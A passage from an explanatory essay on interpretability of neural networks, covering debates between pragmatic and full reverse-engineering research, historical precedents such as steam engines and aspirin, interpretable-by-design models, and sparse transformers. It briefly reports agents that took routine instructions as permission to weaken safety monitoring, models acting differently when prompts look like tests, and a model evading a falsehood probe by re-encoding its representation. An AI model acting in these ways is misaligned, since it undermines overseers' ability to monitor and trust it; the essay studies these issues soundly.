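Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied that planning for impact steers people away from important discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their work would change the world. The team grants that he might be right. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but they think most researchers already tend to choose work they find beautiful and would benefit from a push towards planning for impact.

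Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the older aim of understanding networks fully. He compares pragmatic methods to fixing a program by printing a few values and guessing from them what went wrong. A programmer who uses a debugger instead can see everything at each step, and will often discover several false assumptions at once. Gao argues that pragmatic methods may work on today's models without anyone knowing why, in which case nobody can tell when they will stop working. He sees this as a serious risk because he expects the most powerful future systems to look very different from current ones.

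Gao would also measure success, but with harsher tests. Researchers should be able to replace a network's activations with ones predicted from their explanation without reducing its performance. They should also be able to disable everything outside the circuit they have identified without losing the behaviour. He says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so the field has to start with weaker ones and work up. Goodfire's simulation test of its neuron descriptions is a weaker test of the first kind. Gao himself trains small networks to have few connections, and his next goal would be a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

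A critic who replied to Gao doubted that full understanding is possible even for a single question. Being certain why a model did something requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns the explanation, which requires understanding the whole network. This is difficult in practice as well as in theory, because some components take over when others fail. The critic wondered why Gao didn't call himself a pragmatist if he would settle for a good but incomplete answer. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the possible benefits justify the risk.

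For decisions about models that companies are releasing now, the lag favours the pragmatists. A two-week project can finish while people are still using the model it studies, whereas GPT-1 is eight years old and Gao's interpretable version of it doesn't exist yet. It makes sense for a developer with a release date to put most of its interpretability staff on the kind of work that Lindsey's and Nanda's teams now do.

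But the lag doesn't count against Gao's programme in the same way, because pragmatic tools depend on features of current models that may not last. The confusion in Gemini 2.5 Pro was easy to find because the model wrote it down, and newer models write down less of what affects their behaviour. Like testing, pragmatic interpretability can find faults but can't show that none are left. METR's reviewers wanted grounds for confidently ruling out misalignment. If any kind of interpretability could supply them, it would have to be close to what Gao is attempting.

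If full reverse engineering takes many years, the lag is a reason to start early. When Nanda's team changed course, it found it hard to tell whether too many people were working on this. Now that Anthropic's team has also moved away from it, it seems more likely that too few people are.

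## Do people rely on other things that nobody can explain?

People have used many things long before anyone could explain them, and they still use some that nobody can explain. In his 2025 essay, Amodei nevertheless calls people's failure to understand their own AI systems "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". How far the other cases serve as precedents for AI depends on what their users knew without an explanation.

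### Steam, aspirin and ether

Thomas Newcomen built the first steam engine of real economic value in 1712. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot wrote in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* that the theory of these engines was "very little understood", and that attempts to improve them were "directed almost by chance". According to *W. J. M. Rankine and the Rise of Thermodynamics*, Rudolf Clausius solved the main remaining puzzle in 1850, 138 years after Newcomen's engine, by reconciling Carnot's ideas with the discovery that heat and work can turn into each other.

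Engine builders meanwhile knew why they had put in every boiler, piston and condenser, and they could measure the results. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* describes how mine owners in Cornwall, who had to bring in coal by sea, began sponsoring a monthly report on the county's pumping engines in 1811. It gave each engine's design and its "duty", the work it did with a given amount of coal. Engineers copied what worked and tried small changes, and efficiency rose quickly until about 1846.

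Much of the gain came from high-pressure steam, which no theory of the time could explain. The Cornish figures were more than double those of James Watt's best engine. In 1838 a critic named G. H. Palmer refused to believe them because they contradicted the accepted theory of heat, which was wrong.

Thermodynamics eventually supplied a limit. If an engine takes in heat at one temperature and gives it off at a lower one, both measured from absolute zero, the largest share of the heat that it can turn into work is

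1 − (lower temperature / higher temperature)

With steam at 105 °C (378 kelvin) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 kelvin), the limit is 17%. High-pressure steam is hotter, and at 145 °C the limit rises to 25%. Real engines fall well short of this, but the formula helps explain the Cornish results and also applies to engines that nobody has built. However, Carnot's work did not immediately lead to more efficient engines, according to the American Physical Society's *June 12, 1824* (2009).

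Aspirin's users waited less time for an explanation. Montinari, Minelli and De Caterina (2019), in *The first 3500 years of aspirin history from its roots*, recount that an English clergyman, Edward Stone, gave willow bark extract to 50 patients with fever and reported in 1763 that it worked. The German company Bayer made a related compound in pure form in 1897 and registered it as "Aspirin" in 1899. In 1966 the New York Times still called it "the wonder drug that nobody understands", although chemists knew its structure and doctors knew what it did for pain and fever.

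In 1971, 72 years after aspirin went on sale, John Vane discovered that it blocks the production of prostaglandins. Some of these substances cause inflammation, pain and fever, while others protect the stomach lining from acid. *The mechanism of action of aspirin* (2003) points out that the discovery therefore explained both the drug's benefits and its side effects.

Over 300 million patients a year receive general anaesthesia, according to *Windows to Consciousness*, yet how the drugs cause a reversible loss of consciousness "has not been well understood", in the words of *Perioperative Cerebral Metabolism in Patients Under General Anaesthesia With Sevoflurane or Propofol*. William Morton first publicly demonstrated surgery under ether in 1846. *The short (and messy) life of the protagon theory of anaesthesia* (Perkins-McVey, 2026) traces theories of how anaesthetics work back to 1847, when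 two German researchers proposed that ether acted on fats in the brain. Theories based on fats now compete with others based on proteins.

Anaesthetists do know how much anaesthetic to give. For gases, they have long used as a guide the concentration in the lungs at which half of patients don't respond to a standard surgical stimulus. *Electroencephalographic Patterns Associated with the Pharmacokinetics and Pharmacodynamics of GABAergic Agents* calls this an empirical measure, and describes how anaesthetists also watch the patient's brain waves during the operation.

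So Amodei is wrong if he means that people have never before relied on a technology they couldn't explain. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that language models differ from these earlier technologies because people can't explain the thing they made. Steam engineers knew what every part of their engines was for, and chemists knew exactly what aspirin was. They couldn't explain heat or the human body, which nobody had designed.

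Selective breeding is a precedent for making things without being able to explain how they work. Farmers produced new kinds of wheat and cattle for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was, which fits the idea that models are grown more than built. But farmers had generations to find out how a new variety behaved, and models can do things that crops and cattle can't, such as write software. Amodei concedes in a footnote that people understand many systems in principle but not in detail, and lists economies, snowflakes and human brain development.

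### Alchemy

Machine learning researchers argued over these precedents in December 2017. Ali Rahimi of Google said that "machine learning has become alchemy" while accepting an award at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers had methods that worked but didn't know why they worked.

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, because theorists don't take on a complicated phenomenon until it has practical importance. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He likened criticising the field for its lack of theory to criticising Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not doing Carnot's later work on thermodynamics. He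 also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years, although the networks worked well, when nobody could prove that training them would succeed.

Rahimi's collaborator replied that they had never asked for less invention. Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, explained that by "rigor" they mainly meant better experiments, and that they were objecting to people who tried things until they beat a benchmark. One of their examples was that changing the order in which a computer adds up numbers could lead gradient descent to a dramatically different solution. In exact arithmetic the order makes no difference, so a method this sensitive deserves investigation. (Another of their examples turned out to be an ordinary software bug, which Recht acknowledged.)

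The experience of the Cornish engineers supports both sides. They made great progress without a theory, as LeCun would expect, and they did it through the kind of careful, shared measurement that Recht wanted.

LeCun's precedents are less reassuring about any particular model. A single theory covers all heat engines, and researchers may one day have a comparable theory of why training works. That theory still might not explain why one model ranked 9.11 above 9.9, because the error depended on what that model had happened to learn. The precedents also don't show how long an explanation will take, since one took 72 years, another took 138, and the third still hasn't been found.

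### Other people's minds

*Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that some AI experts dismiss the black-box problem because we depend on other people all day, even though human minds are often inscrutable too. Psychologists have found that people sometimes invent logical reasons for choices they made by intuition. Claude did something similar when it said it had carried the 1 in a sum it had added another way.

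Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) point out that judges, recruiters and doctors often don't explain their decisions, and found in three experiments that people demand less transparency from humans than from algorithms. According to Young's (2022) summary for the British Psychological Society, the researchers attribute this to people's mistaken belief that they understand how others make decisions.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, turned this into a charge of double standards. They agree that transparency is desirable, but worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions can be. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, lays the argument out in two premises:

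1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to be concerned that opaque AI should be more transparent.

Hill rejects the second premise, which looks weak. If a hospital's surgeons could never explain their mistakes, the hospital would have a reason to raise its standard for surgeons but no reason to lower its standard for machines. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further, defending a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

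The first premise is stronger, at least for brains. Biologists are still puzzled by even the worm with 302 neurons, although they have its complete wiring diagram. The diagram shows which neurons are connected but not how strongly each affects the next, which the weights of an artificial neural network do show. Experiments on people are harder still. Henry describes a laboratory that records the brain's electrical response to grammatical errors through 64 channels and averages it over many trials. When the volunteers only had to read the sentences, without answering questions about them, the signal disappeared.

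Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, told Kahn in March 2025 that within a year or two researchers would understand how models think better than how people think, because they can do any experiment they like on a model. He is right about the experiments, but there is no agreed way to check his forecast. People also trust their colleagues for reasons other than an understanding of how their brains work, and most of those reasons don't apply to models.

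People have similar minds. Kahn notes that human mistakes tend to fall into familiar patterns, while language models can fail in ways that would be very unlikely for a human. A tired bookkeeper may swap two digits, so a colleague knows to check for that. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, a mistake we wouldn't expect from a bookkeeper.

People also tend to act consistently with the reasons they give. A loan officer who rejects someone for a low income will find it awkward to approve the next applicant with the same income, so the stated reason starts to shape later decisions even if it was partly invented. A language model's explanation doesn't necessarily affect its later decisions in this way, although developers could train models so that it does.

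Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that only humans can bear moral responsibility, so humans need a prominent place in any arrangement that uses opaque systems. They imagine a security system that wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat. A guard who has to decide what happens next can look at the video and see that there is no weapon. If the system instead controls its own weapon, nobody may be able to stop the attack. They accept that putting a human in charge doesn't always help, since the person may not understand the system or may be far too slow to intervene, as in high-speed trading. But they think people with good judgment and enough knowledge of what a system does can use it responsibly without being able to explain it.

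The last difference is that companies can copy a model. Suppose loan officers at three lenders each wrongly refuse 1 good applicant in 100, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all three refuse the same good applicant is one in a million. If the lenders all use the same model, with the same error rate, and give it the same information, the chance is still 1 in 100, because the second and third lenders will repeat the first one's mistake. But a developer who finds the fault can correct every copy at once, which nobody can do with loan officers.

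### Is a good record enough?

Anaesthetists rely on a record of results rather than a theory, and some philosophers think this is enough for AI too. The ethicist Alex John London made a similar argument about medical AI in 2019, and Doboszewski and Elder quote a related view, called *computational reliabilism*, from a 2021 paper by Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma. Under this view, researchers are justified in believing an AI system's results if the process that produces them is trustworthy most of the time. They don't need to know how the system works inside, just as biologists could trust a microscope without understanding its optics.

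Doboszewski and Elder consider pictures of black holes, which astronomers reconstruct from patchy radio data that fit many different images. They would allow opaque machine learning here, but only where other methods can independently check the results. In those cases they see little need to develop explainable methods.

That condition is easy to meet when a model writes a proof that a computer can check line by line, but harder in new conditions, because a track record covers only the conditions in which people compiled it. Astronomers, for example, don't fully understand why their simulations of the hot gas around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy succeed or fail. Doboszewski and Elder warn that a learning system that depends on those simulations would have the same problem. People constantly use language models in new conditions, and if a model behaves differently when a prompt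 looks like a test, its test record is a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

People also have little time to build up a record of how a model performs. The aspirin on sale today is the same molecule that was sold in 1899, so more than a century of experience applies to it. Much of what people learn from using one model may not hold for the next. Wood and Rebera point out that developers may replace a system before anyone has finished reviewing it.

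Even decades of use may not reveal a rare failure. Aspirin went on sale in 1899. Doctors first described Reye's syndrome, a life-threatening illness that mostly affects children, in 1963, and in 1965 one of them suggested a link with aspirin and related drugs. *Studying the Evolving Knowledge of Adverse Drug Reactions* reports that a study confirmed the link only in 1980, by comparing seven children who had the illness with 16 who didn't.

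Vane had worked out aspirin's main mechanism nine years earlier, but that hadn't revealed the danger either. Nobody knew how the drug contributed to the illness, but *Learning Lessons from Adverse Drug Reactions in Children* attributes a large fall in cases to the advice not to give it to children. Similarly, AI researchers might explain most of what a model does and still miss a rare fault, and developers might prevent a fault that they can't explain.

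### When people are owed a reason

A good record is not enough when people have a right to know why a decision was made. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to the specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Similar rules are starting to appear in recruitment. Young reported in 2022 that some US states require companies that use algorithms in hiring to explain the steps of the process.

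Suppose a lender can show that its model is right about 99% of applicants. A woman the lender refused still doesn't know whether she is in the other 1%, whether the lender recorded her income wrongly, or what she would have to change to get the loan.

A lender can give the applicant a reason without reverse-engineering the network. If the model approves the same application with a higher income, "your income is too low" is a true and useful reason, though perhaps not the only one. A lender that skips this check and asks a language model to write a plausible letter hasn't given her a reliable reason. The Act applies equally when a loan officer makes the decision, so the law holds people and models to the same standard, at least for refused credit.

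## Can capable systems be built to be understandable from the start?

A lender that decides by a short list of rules doesn't have to work out afterwards why it refused someone, because the rule that applied is the reason. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use models of this kind for high-stakes decisions. In her sense, a model is usually interpretable because its designers restrict its form so that people can follow how it reaches each output. Such a model is its own explanation, so her dilemma about explaining black boxes doesn't arise.

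She also has practical reasons. COMPAS, the program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, takes no account of how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin thinks many may not know about it. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If the people filling in the forms get each one wrong 1% of the time, the share of defendants with at least one error is

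1 − 0.99^130 = 0.73

With three pieces of information it would be 3%.

### Three rules against 130 questions

Rudin's main example is a model that predicts whether police will arrest someone again within two years. In paraphrase, the whole model is:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
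3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Daniel, an invented defendant, is 22 and has two prior offences. He is too old for the first rule but meets the second, so the model predicts an arrest. It would have predicted no arrest if he had only one prior offence, and it will predict none once he turns 24 if he commits no more offences. His lawyer could reasonably ask why turning 24 should change the prediction. The lawyer for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences could object that a woman of the same age with the same record would have got the opposite prediction. Both objections are easy to raise because anyone can read the rules.

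A program called CORELS found these rules in records from Broward County, Florida. As Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, explain, it looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of wrong predictions + 0.005 × number of rules

An extra rule therefore has to correct about 31 of the roughly 6,200 training records to improve a list's score. The program discards whole groups of lists as soon as it can prove that none of them will beat the best one found so far. When it finishes, it has proved that no other list built from the same conditions scores better on the training data.

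Angelino and colleagues used records of 6,907 people, repeatedly training on nine tenths of them and testing on the rest. The resulting lists were nearly identical to the one above and were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. In a test group of about 690 people, chance typically moves the accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, so the two are effectively tied. Neither result is impressive, since always predicting "no" would be right 54% of the time.

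Both models also wrongly predicted a new crime more often for Black defendants than for white ones, although the rules don't mention race. Angelino and colleagues point out that the Black defendants in these records tended to be younger and have longer criminal histories. Being able to read the rules makes it easier to find the source of such a difference but doesn't settle whether the rules are fair.

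COMPAS is probably not very complicated, so matching it shows little about neural networks. The same study provides better evidence for Rudin's case. It also tested random forests and other methods that produce much more complicated models, and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy on this data.

### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

Rudin argues that interpretable models are not necessarily less accurate, though many people assume they are. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on any fixed set of data. Her team gained more from being able to read the models, which exposed errors in the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize. She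 reports that the black boxes performed no better.

Her explanation for such results starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues roughly as follows:

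- Outcomes such as arrests are noisy. Two people with the same age and record may have different fates, and no model that knows only their age and record can be right about both.
- Noise hides small differences between models, so a large set of them look about equally good.
- A complicated model often has a simpler neighbour that makes nearly the same predictions.
- A large set of good models is therefore likely to contain a simple one.

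*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that simple models exist among the good ones, but only under certain assumptions, which a given dataset may not meet. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that if several very different algorithms perform similarly on a dataset, a simple model is more likely to match them. The Broward County records easily meet this condition.

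On other tables of data, simpler models perform worse. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven tables, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. On one table, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.815 and a single decision tree scored 0.787. On another, XGBoost scored 0.638, the single tree 0.448 and logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, 0.224. A neural network designed to be interpretable scored 0.634 on that table, but on a third it scored 0.878 to XGBoost's 0.942. So choosing an interpretable model sometimes lowers performance, but a better design can sometimes remove most of the loss.

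One popular design, the additive model, shows where accuracy can get lost. It computes

score = f1(x1) + f2(x2) + …

where each f is a curve that a person can look at, such as one showing how risk falls with age. This form can't express "exactly one input is on", which the nine-number network computes. The scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to f1(0) + f2(0) + f1(1) + f2(1), and so do the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0). But the right answers add up to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tables but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many variables acting together.

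Adding a term for each pair of inputs solves the problem with two inputs but makes the model harder to read. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that standard methods learn pair terms too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. A model can therefore have a form classed as interpretable and still be too complicated for anyone to understand. Koike restricted every term to a simple bump instead. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as the models with irregular terms.

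Interpretable models also take work to find. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was reliably best, and none of the table properties they measured helped much in choosing a method. Methods that search for very short models took significantly longer to train. For a court or a bank, a few extra hours of computing matter little compared with a bad decision.

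### Pictures and language

Rudin's best evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or income. A single pixel or audio sample means almost nothing by itself, so a short rule about pixels would be useless.

Rudin recommends classifying pictures with networks that compare parts of a new picture with prototypes from the training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known clay-colored sparrows. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. A person can look at each comparison and disagree with it, but an ordinary deep network still determines what counts as a resemblance.

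By 2025 Rudin accepted that "unimaginably complex" neural networks dominate both vision and language. She attributes this to a lack of noise, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. That explanation fits pictures better than language, where several next words are often possible. But her argument also requires a simple model that performs nearly as well as the complicated one, and language seems to lack one, since nobody has found a short set of rules that can produce fluent prose.

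### Language models with most weights at zero

Designers can still restrict a language model's form without making it small enough to fit on a page. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights are zero. A zero weight amounts to no connection, so a researcher has only a few connections to follow from each neuron.

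They trained the models on Python code in the usual way, except that after every update the program kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. It kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about 1 in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one with every other part of the model frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary *dense* models that predicted text equally well.

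One task is to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark, single or double. The circuit for it has 12 parts and nine connections. Early in the network, one neuron activates at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model chooses.

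Another circuit determines whether the model closes one square bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two of them among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 40 average only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so studying the sparse model had revealed a flaw in networks that were not designed to be readable.

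*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on work done in Anthropic's fellowship programme, confirms that sparse models usually have smaller circuits but questions whether those circuits reflect how the models actually work. To test this, the author searched for a circuit that performs a nonsensical task, answering "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found one with about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. A sensible version of the task needed about 10 parts.

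In a fairer test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Many of the circuits it found did badly when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time. The post attributes these failures to the search method and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. It also warns against judging circuits only by how small and accurate they are, because this rewards explanations that look good but mislead.

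Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by studying one weight at a time. They removed a weight, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. For example, one weight mattered around words such as "called" and "shouted".

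| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable short rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| A second sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| The dense counterpart of the second model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes a large difference, but even in OpenAI's model 85% of the remaining weights have no such rule.

A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense one of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method ever to produce a leading model. Better engineering might reduce the computing power needed, though the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram claims that making a system legible limits what it can do.

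In a forum comment, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says having to train new models is a downside he accepts because the circuits are so clean. His group would rather use sparse models to learn what to look for in dense ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translation between their activations. When they changed the kind of quotation mark represented in the sparse model's activations and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

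### Language models built around named concepts

A less demanding approach restricts only the network's last steps. In a *concept bottleneck* model, the network first estimates how strongly each concept on a named list is present, then computes its output from those estimates. If the list leaves out something important, the model can't use it. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how designers limit the resulting loss in performance by adding a second channel for unnamed information. They then have to train the model not to send the named concepts through that channel, where nobody would see them.

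Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied this idea to Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. No suitable list of concepts existed, so they built a system that extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used them to label over a trillion tokens of text. The senior author, Julius Adebayo, also led the study that tested heat maps on networks with random weights.

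In Steerling, the score for each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts and from the parts without names. Suppose "simmer" has a score of 3.2, of which 1.9 comes from "cooking", 0.8 from "instructions" and 0.5 from the rest. Turning "cooking" off would lower the score to 1.3. Breaking down the score this way doesn't require a separate explanation method, which might be wrong.

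Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from the concepts and how much from less training. To measure the effect of the concepts directly, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without them, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The concepts reduced performance only slightly, the reduction didn't grow with scale, and larger models used the named concepts more. These results are much more encouraging than those for sparse weights, although Steerling is far smaller than Kimi K3.

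Steerling also explains much less than a sparse circuit does. The exact sum covers only what happens after an ordinary transformer has read the text and determined which concepts are present. OpenAI could have used the sum, like neuron labels, to see that "permission" influenced what its agents wrote, but not to see why they took a routine coding instruction as permission.

### Choosing what a model learns

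Networks sometimes become easier to interpret by accident, as the retrained InceptionV1 did. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretability to control what a model learns during training.

Goodfire's example is a text that solves a maths problem in the style of a pirate. Training on many such texts improves a model's maths but also makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses the features from a sparse autoencoder to break each training update into labelled parts, such as arithmetic, pirate speech and sentences that begin with "So". A person, or another language model following written principles, could then keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate speech. Deleting the pirate part of the update doesn't work, because the model learns it another way, but Goodfire says other algorithms work.

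The main worry is that training a model to score well on an interpretability tool may make the tool unreliable. Suppose a model represents "this statement is false" by the activations (1, 0), and a probe detects falsehood by reading the first number. If training penalises the model whenever the probe reads 1, the model could stop making false statements. Or it could keep making them but represent falsehood as (0, 1), which later layers can use just as well. The probe would then read 0 and miss the false statements.

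Goodfire's remedy is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model as the copy processes text written by the model in training. Moving the signal from (1, 0) to (0, 1) no longer helps, because the copy doesn't change, so the model in training has to write something different. It could still write falsehoods that the copy fails to recognise, but Goodfire reports that the method reduced false statements and held up over billions of tokens of training. The company was surprised that the probe also still worked on the trained model itself.

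Amodei wants to keep interpretability as an independent test of finished models, and a tool that has helped to train a model is no longer independent. Goodfire suggests training with tools that need little compute and testing with different, more thorough ones, but acknowledges that this is hypothetical. The testing tools would add little if they shared an assumption with the training tools, such as that a model stores concepts as vectors, because both might then miss the same problems.

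### A legal test for black boxes

Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Evidence from Broward County and the FICO contest suggests that this rule would already exclude some black boxes in criminal justice and credit scoring. It would not affect the leading chatbots and coding agents, because no available interpretable model does their work as well.

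She also proposes a weaker rule, that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. A company releasing a small open language model could cite Steerling, which scores about 10% lower and explains only its last step. The makers of the most capable models would have no comparable interpretable model to cite.

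## Is the opacity inherent or temporary?

People who call neural networks inherently opaque may mean any of these things:

- Nobody could ever explain the networks, whatever tools they had.
- People could explain them, but only at a cost in time, computing power or performance that they wouldn't accept.
- People haven't explained them with the tools they have so far.

Present tools haven't explained today's large models. Computing power is also an obstacle, since OpenAI's sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as ordinary ones. Showing that nobody could ever explain a network is much harder, because it requires ruling out tools that don't exist yet. Several arguments for a permanent limit support only a weaker claim, either that present tools fall short or that computing power is an obstacle.

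### Questions that nobody could answer

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls permanent opacity *deep*. When a bank's system refuses a customer a loan, the opacity is *shallow* if the bank could find out why but doesn't tell her, *standard* if the bank's experts don't know why either, and *deep* if the experts could not possibly find out.

His examples of deep opacity come from data protection. Suppose a hospital wants to publish its records without names and asks an expert whether anyone could still identify the patients. The expert tries every known method and can't identify anyone. But somebody may later invent a better method or combine the records with another dataset. If the records give nationalities and only one Icelander lives in the town, a list of residents reveals who that patient is. The expert can't justify answering "no" because the answer depends on methods and data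 that don't exist yet.

Müller classes neural networks as a case of standard opacity, and that seems right for most questions about them. For example, OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the safety monitoring. The reason they did so depends on their weights and what they had read, which no future invention can change. The question of whether *any* prompt could ever make a model do something dangerous is more like the hospital's question, especially if people will connect the model to tools that don't exist yet. Even a complete explanation of the network wouldn't settle it, because the answer depends partly on those tools.

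### Computations without shortcuts

To add up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, you can do 999 additions or use the formula n(n + 1)/2, which gives 500,500 at once. A process is *computationally irreducible* if it has no such shortcut, so you can only find out what it will do by carrying out all its steps. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning* (2024), the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argues that trained networks get their power from such processes.

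Wolfram reached this view by training systems much simpler than neural networks, such as grids of cells that each follow a simple rule. He made small random changes to the rules and kept the successful ones. The systems learned their tasks, but pictures of what they were doing looked very complicated. Wolfram concludes that training finds some complicated process that happens to give the right outputs, rather than building a tidy mechanism. He compares this to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the builder can explain the wall's pattern only by saying that these were the stones available. He thinks developers could make machine learning understandable only by restricting it to reducible processes, which would probably cause it to lose much of its power.

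In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, applies this to regulation. He calls neural networks "emergent orders" because, like markets, they result from what people do but nobody designed them. He expects engineers to make networks fairly or perhaps even very predictable, but never perfectly so. He therefore thinks laws that demand perfect explainability are unlikely to age well.

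One weakness in the argument is that Wolfram expects the processes inside trained systems to be irreducible but hasn't proved it. A process can look irreducible when it isn't. Stein and Raidl mention a standard example from population biology, in which each value comes from the one before it:

next x = 4x(1 − x)

Starting from 0.51, the value after ten rounds is 0.53049. Starting from 0.52, it is 0.99577. The values jump around in between, and someone who had only watched them might well conclude that there was no way to skip ahead. But there is an exact formula for the value after n rounds:

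sin²(2ⁿ · arcsin √x)

Here x is the starting value. Setting n = 10 gives both results without the intermediate steps. The formula also shows why the results are so far apart: each round doubles an angle, so ten rounds multiply any small difference between two starting angles by 1,024. Similarly, networks that multiply modulo a prime looked hopelessly complicated to researchers until somebody relabelled the numbers.

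Some computations have no shortcut, and a large model may well contain many of them. Even then, people could explain some of what the model does. Wolfram says that every irreducible system contains reducible pockets, which he calls an "important loophole". Nobody can follow every molecule of a gas, but simple laws still describe its pressure and temperature. Similarly, an economist can predict that a cap on rents will lead to a shortage of flats without knowing anything about individual tenants.

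Wolfram doubts that the pockets of regularity in a neural network will be the ones people care about. For instance, the total loss usually falls along a smooth curve during training, but people can't learn from the curve how the network processes information. But researchers have already found some regularities that are more useful. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento", as they had predicted from their explanation.

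Irreducibility is a bigger problem for guarantees. A developer who wants to promise that a model will never switch off a safeguard has to cover every possible input, including those where nobody can predict the model's behavior without running it. Wolfram thinks people can broadly guarantee what a system will do only if they build it to be reducible. If he is right, researchers might be able to explain any output they study and still be unable to make that promise.

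### Unpredictable training

Stein and Raidl use their population example to make a different point, that tiny differences at the start can have large effects later. They argue that training a network is a complex system, like an ecosystem, and that three of its properties make learning opaque.

The first is sensitivity to the initial weights, which developers usually draw at random. In one study that Stein and Raidl cite, a network learned its task with one way of drawing the weights but never learned it with another that differed in a single parameter. In another study, the choice of initial weights changed the error on new examples by as much as 12 percentage points. Stein and Raidl compare this with the 13.7-point improvement of the best image-recognition programs on a standard test between 2012 and 2017.

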